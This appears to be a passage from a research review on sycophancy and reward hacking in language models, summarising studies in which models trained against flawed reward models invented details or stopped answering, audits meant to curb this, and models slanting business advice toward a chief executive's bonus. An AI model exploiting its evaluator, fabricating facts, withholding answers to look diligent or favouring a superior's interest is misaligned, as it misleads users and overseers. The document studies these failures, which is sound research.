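Neither Tülu 3 nor Olmo 3 cleanly tests the effect of human raters, because AI judges or simple rules chose their preferred answers. Human approval was therefore not the immediate cause of any effect that preference training had on these models, and a small effect would not show that human approval is harmless. In what they describe as a preliminary result, Yang and colleagues found that one collection of human preferences, from Stanford, activated their sycophancy pattern less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did.

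### Learning what a particular reward model pays for

Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean trying to gain income without creating anything of value, for example by lobbying a regulator for a monopoly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) treat the language model as a firm and its reward model as the regulator. They used no human raters. They trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by two larger ones, and used the larger models' average score as the measure of true quality.

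Let $\Delta z_p$ be the increase in the small reward model's score during training, and $\Delta z_g$ the increase in true quality, both in standard deviations. The share of the gain that true quality does not support is

$$1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the reward model's score came without a matching rise in true quality, depending on the pairing of language model and reward model. For example, if the score rises by 1 and quality by 0.4, the share is 60%. True quality mostly levelled off rather than fell.

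Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each using reward models of matched accuracy built on both families. They asked the trained models questions about 300 invented things, such as nonexistent studies and towns, and 300 real facts, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user.

| Language model | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Shift toward the user's wrong suggestion |
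|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% | 57 points |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 49 points |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 52 points |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% | 64 points |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 67 points |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 60 points |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the language models trained on it made up details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, so the language models trained on it stopped answering questions and instead explained how to look up the answers.

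Both language models were already sycophantic, and training did not make either much more or less so, because the reward models gave about the same score to answers that followed a wrong suggestion as to answers that did not. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow if the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, and the covariance condition implies the same.

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores for invented details and the Llama one did not, so fabrication would stop raising scores if a different but equally competent evaluator replaced the Qwen model. The language models had in effect courted a particular evaluator, but by exploiting what it scored highly rather than by agreeing with users. Preference-based training can therefore produce the behaviour that economists describe without producing sycophancy.

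In Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, preference training seems to have increased formatting more consistently than sycophancy. Wang and colleagues looked at published versions of the models and found that formatting such as lists and headings became 15 to 24 percentage points more common at the preference stage in all three. It did not increase further in the verifiable-reward stage.

### Auditing the reward

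Wang and colleagues also tried auditing a random share of the answers during training. For each audited answer, they replaced the small reward model's score with the true-quality score and subtracted a fine if the gap between the two was unusually large. Under Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, rare, heavy fines should deter as well as frequent, light ones if the expected fine is the same, so the researchers made the fine ten times smaller when they audited ten times as often.

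Frequent audits with light fines worked better than rare audits with heavy fines. Without audits, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with heavy fines raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with light fines raised it to 71.4%. Part of the reason seems specific to training, where a few heavily fined answers dominate each adjustment of the model and make learning erratic.

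Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only the answers on which two reward models from different families disagreed by more than a set amount. The judges preferred the resulting model 73.1% of the time, but each audit improved the model only about as much as auditing a randomly chosen answer. The number of audits was also harder to control, because the language model drifted toward answers the reward models disagreed on. This raised the share of answers that had to be audited from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

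There were 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold for an audit, which resembles the clustering of ambulance response times just below eight minutes. The difference between this excess and the result under random audits could be chance. Penalising long answers and using the lower of two reward models' scores, both simpler remedies, did worse than no audits at all.

The audits all used the same language model and reward model, and the results concern overall quality, not sycophancy. Still, the results suggest that a developer can limit the courting of a flawed evaluator by occasionally using a better one. A firm can do the same by having a senior manager review a random sample of its supervisors' ratings.

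### Advice that suits the boss

Outside training, a model can favour a person without hearing that person's opinion. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models from different developers whether a fictional company should cut its spending on research or marketing. The instructions told the model to give objective advice and that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. A document in the file showed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the company was on course to miss that target by $30,000, and a cut could close the gap.

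When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor and 3.5% for those that reported to the board. The difference between the chief executive group and the other two combined is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from the auditor group alone is less certain. There was no such effect for an equipment purchase that did not affect operating income. In a follow-up with four models, the effect was about three times as large when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor as when it went to another executive.

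The comparison with the auditor matters because some response to a missed target is reasonable. But the chief executive could not reward the model, and the study did not compare training methods. The models may simply have taken the reporting line as a hint about whose goals counted. Only five of the eight models clearly responded to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive, and the eight included older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini. Explicitly telling the models to disregard the bonus as a conflict of interest removed about four fifths of the effect.

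### How far the evaluator half holds

Sycophancy arises at several stages of training, so the claim that it comes mainly from preference-based training is too strong. Base models defer to claims before anyone rewards them for it, supervised fine-tuning adds much of the agreement in opinions and advice, and Olmo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions came after its preference stage. Reasoning training also seems to teach models to influence the ratings users give them, so courting evaluators does not depend on preference training either.

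The evidence better supports a conditional claim, that preference training increases sycophancy when the preferred answers, or the models that wrote them, tend to give in to the user, and can reduce it when they tend to hold firm. The strongest evidence comes from Blank and colleagues, who reversed the preference by swapping the labels and kept everything else the same. It is less clear whether human raters favor agreement enough to matter. Sharma and colleagues found a modest preference for agreement in one large set of ratings, and the GPT-4o update suggests a stronger one when users rate answers to their own questions. Neither provides a direct comparison between people who rate answers to their own prompts and people who rate answers to a stranger's.
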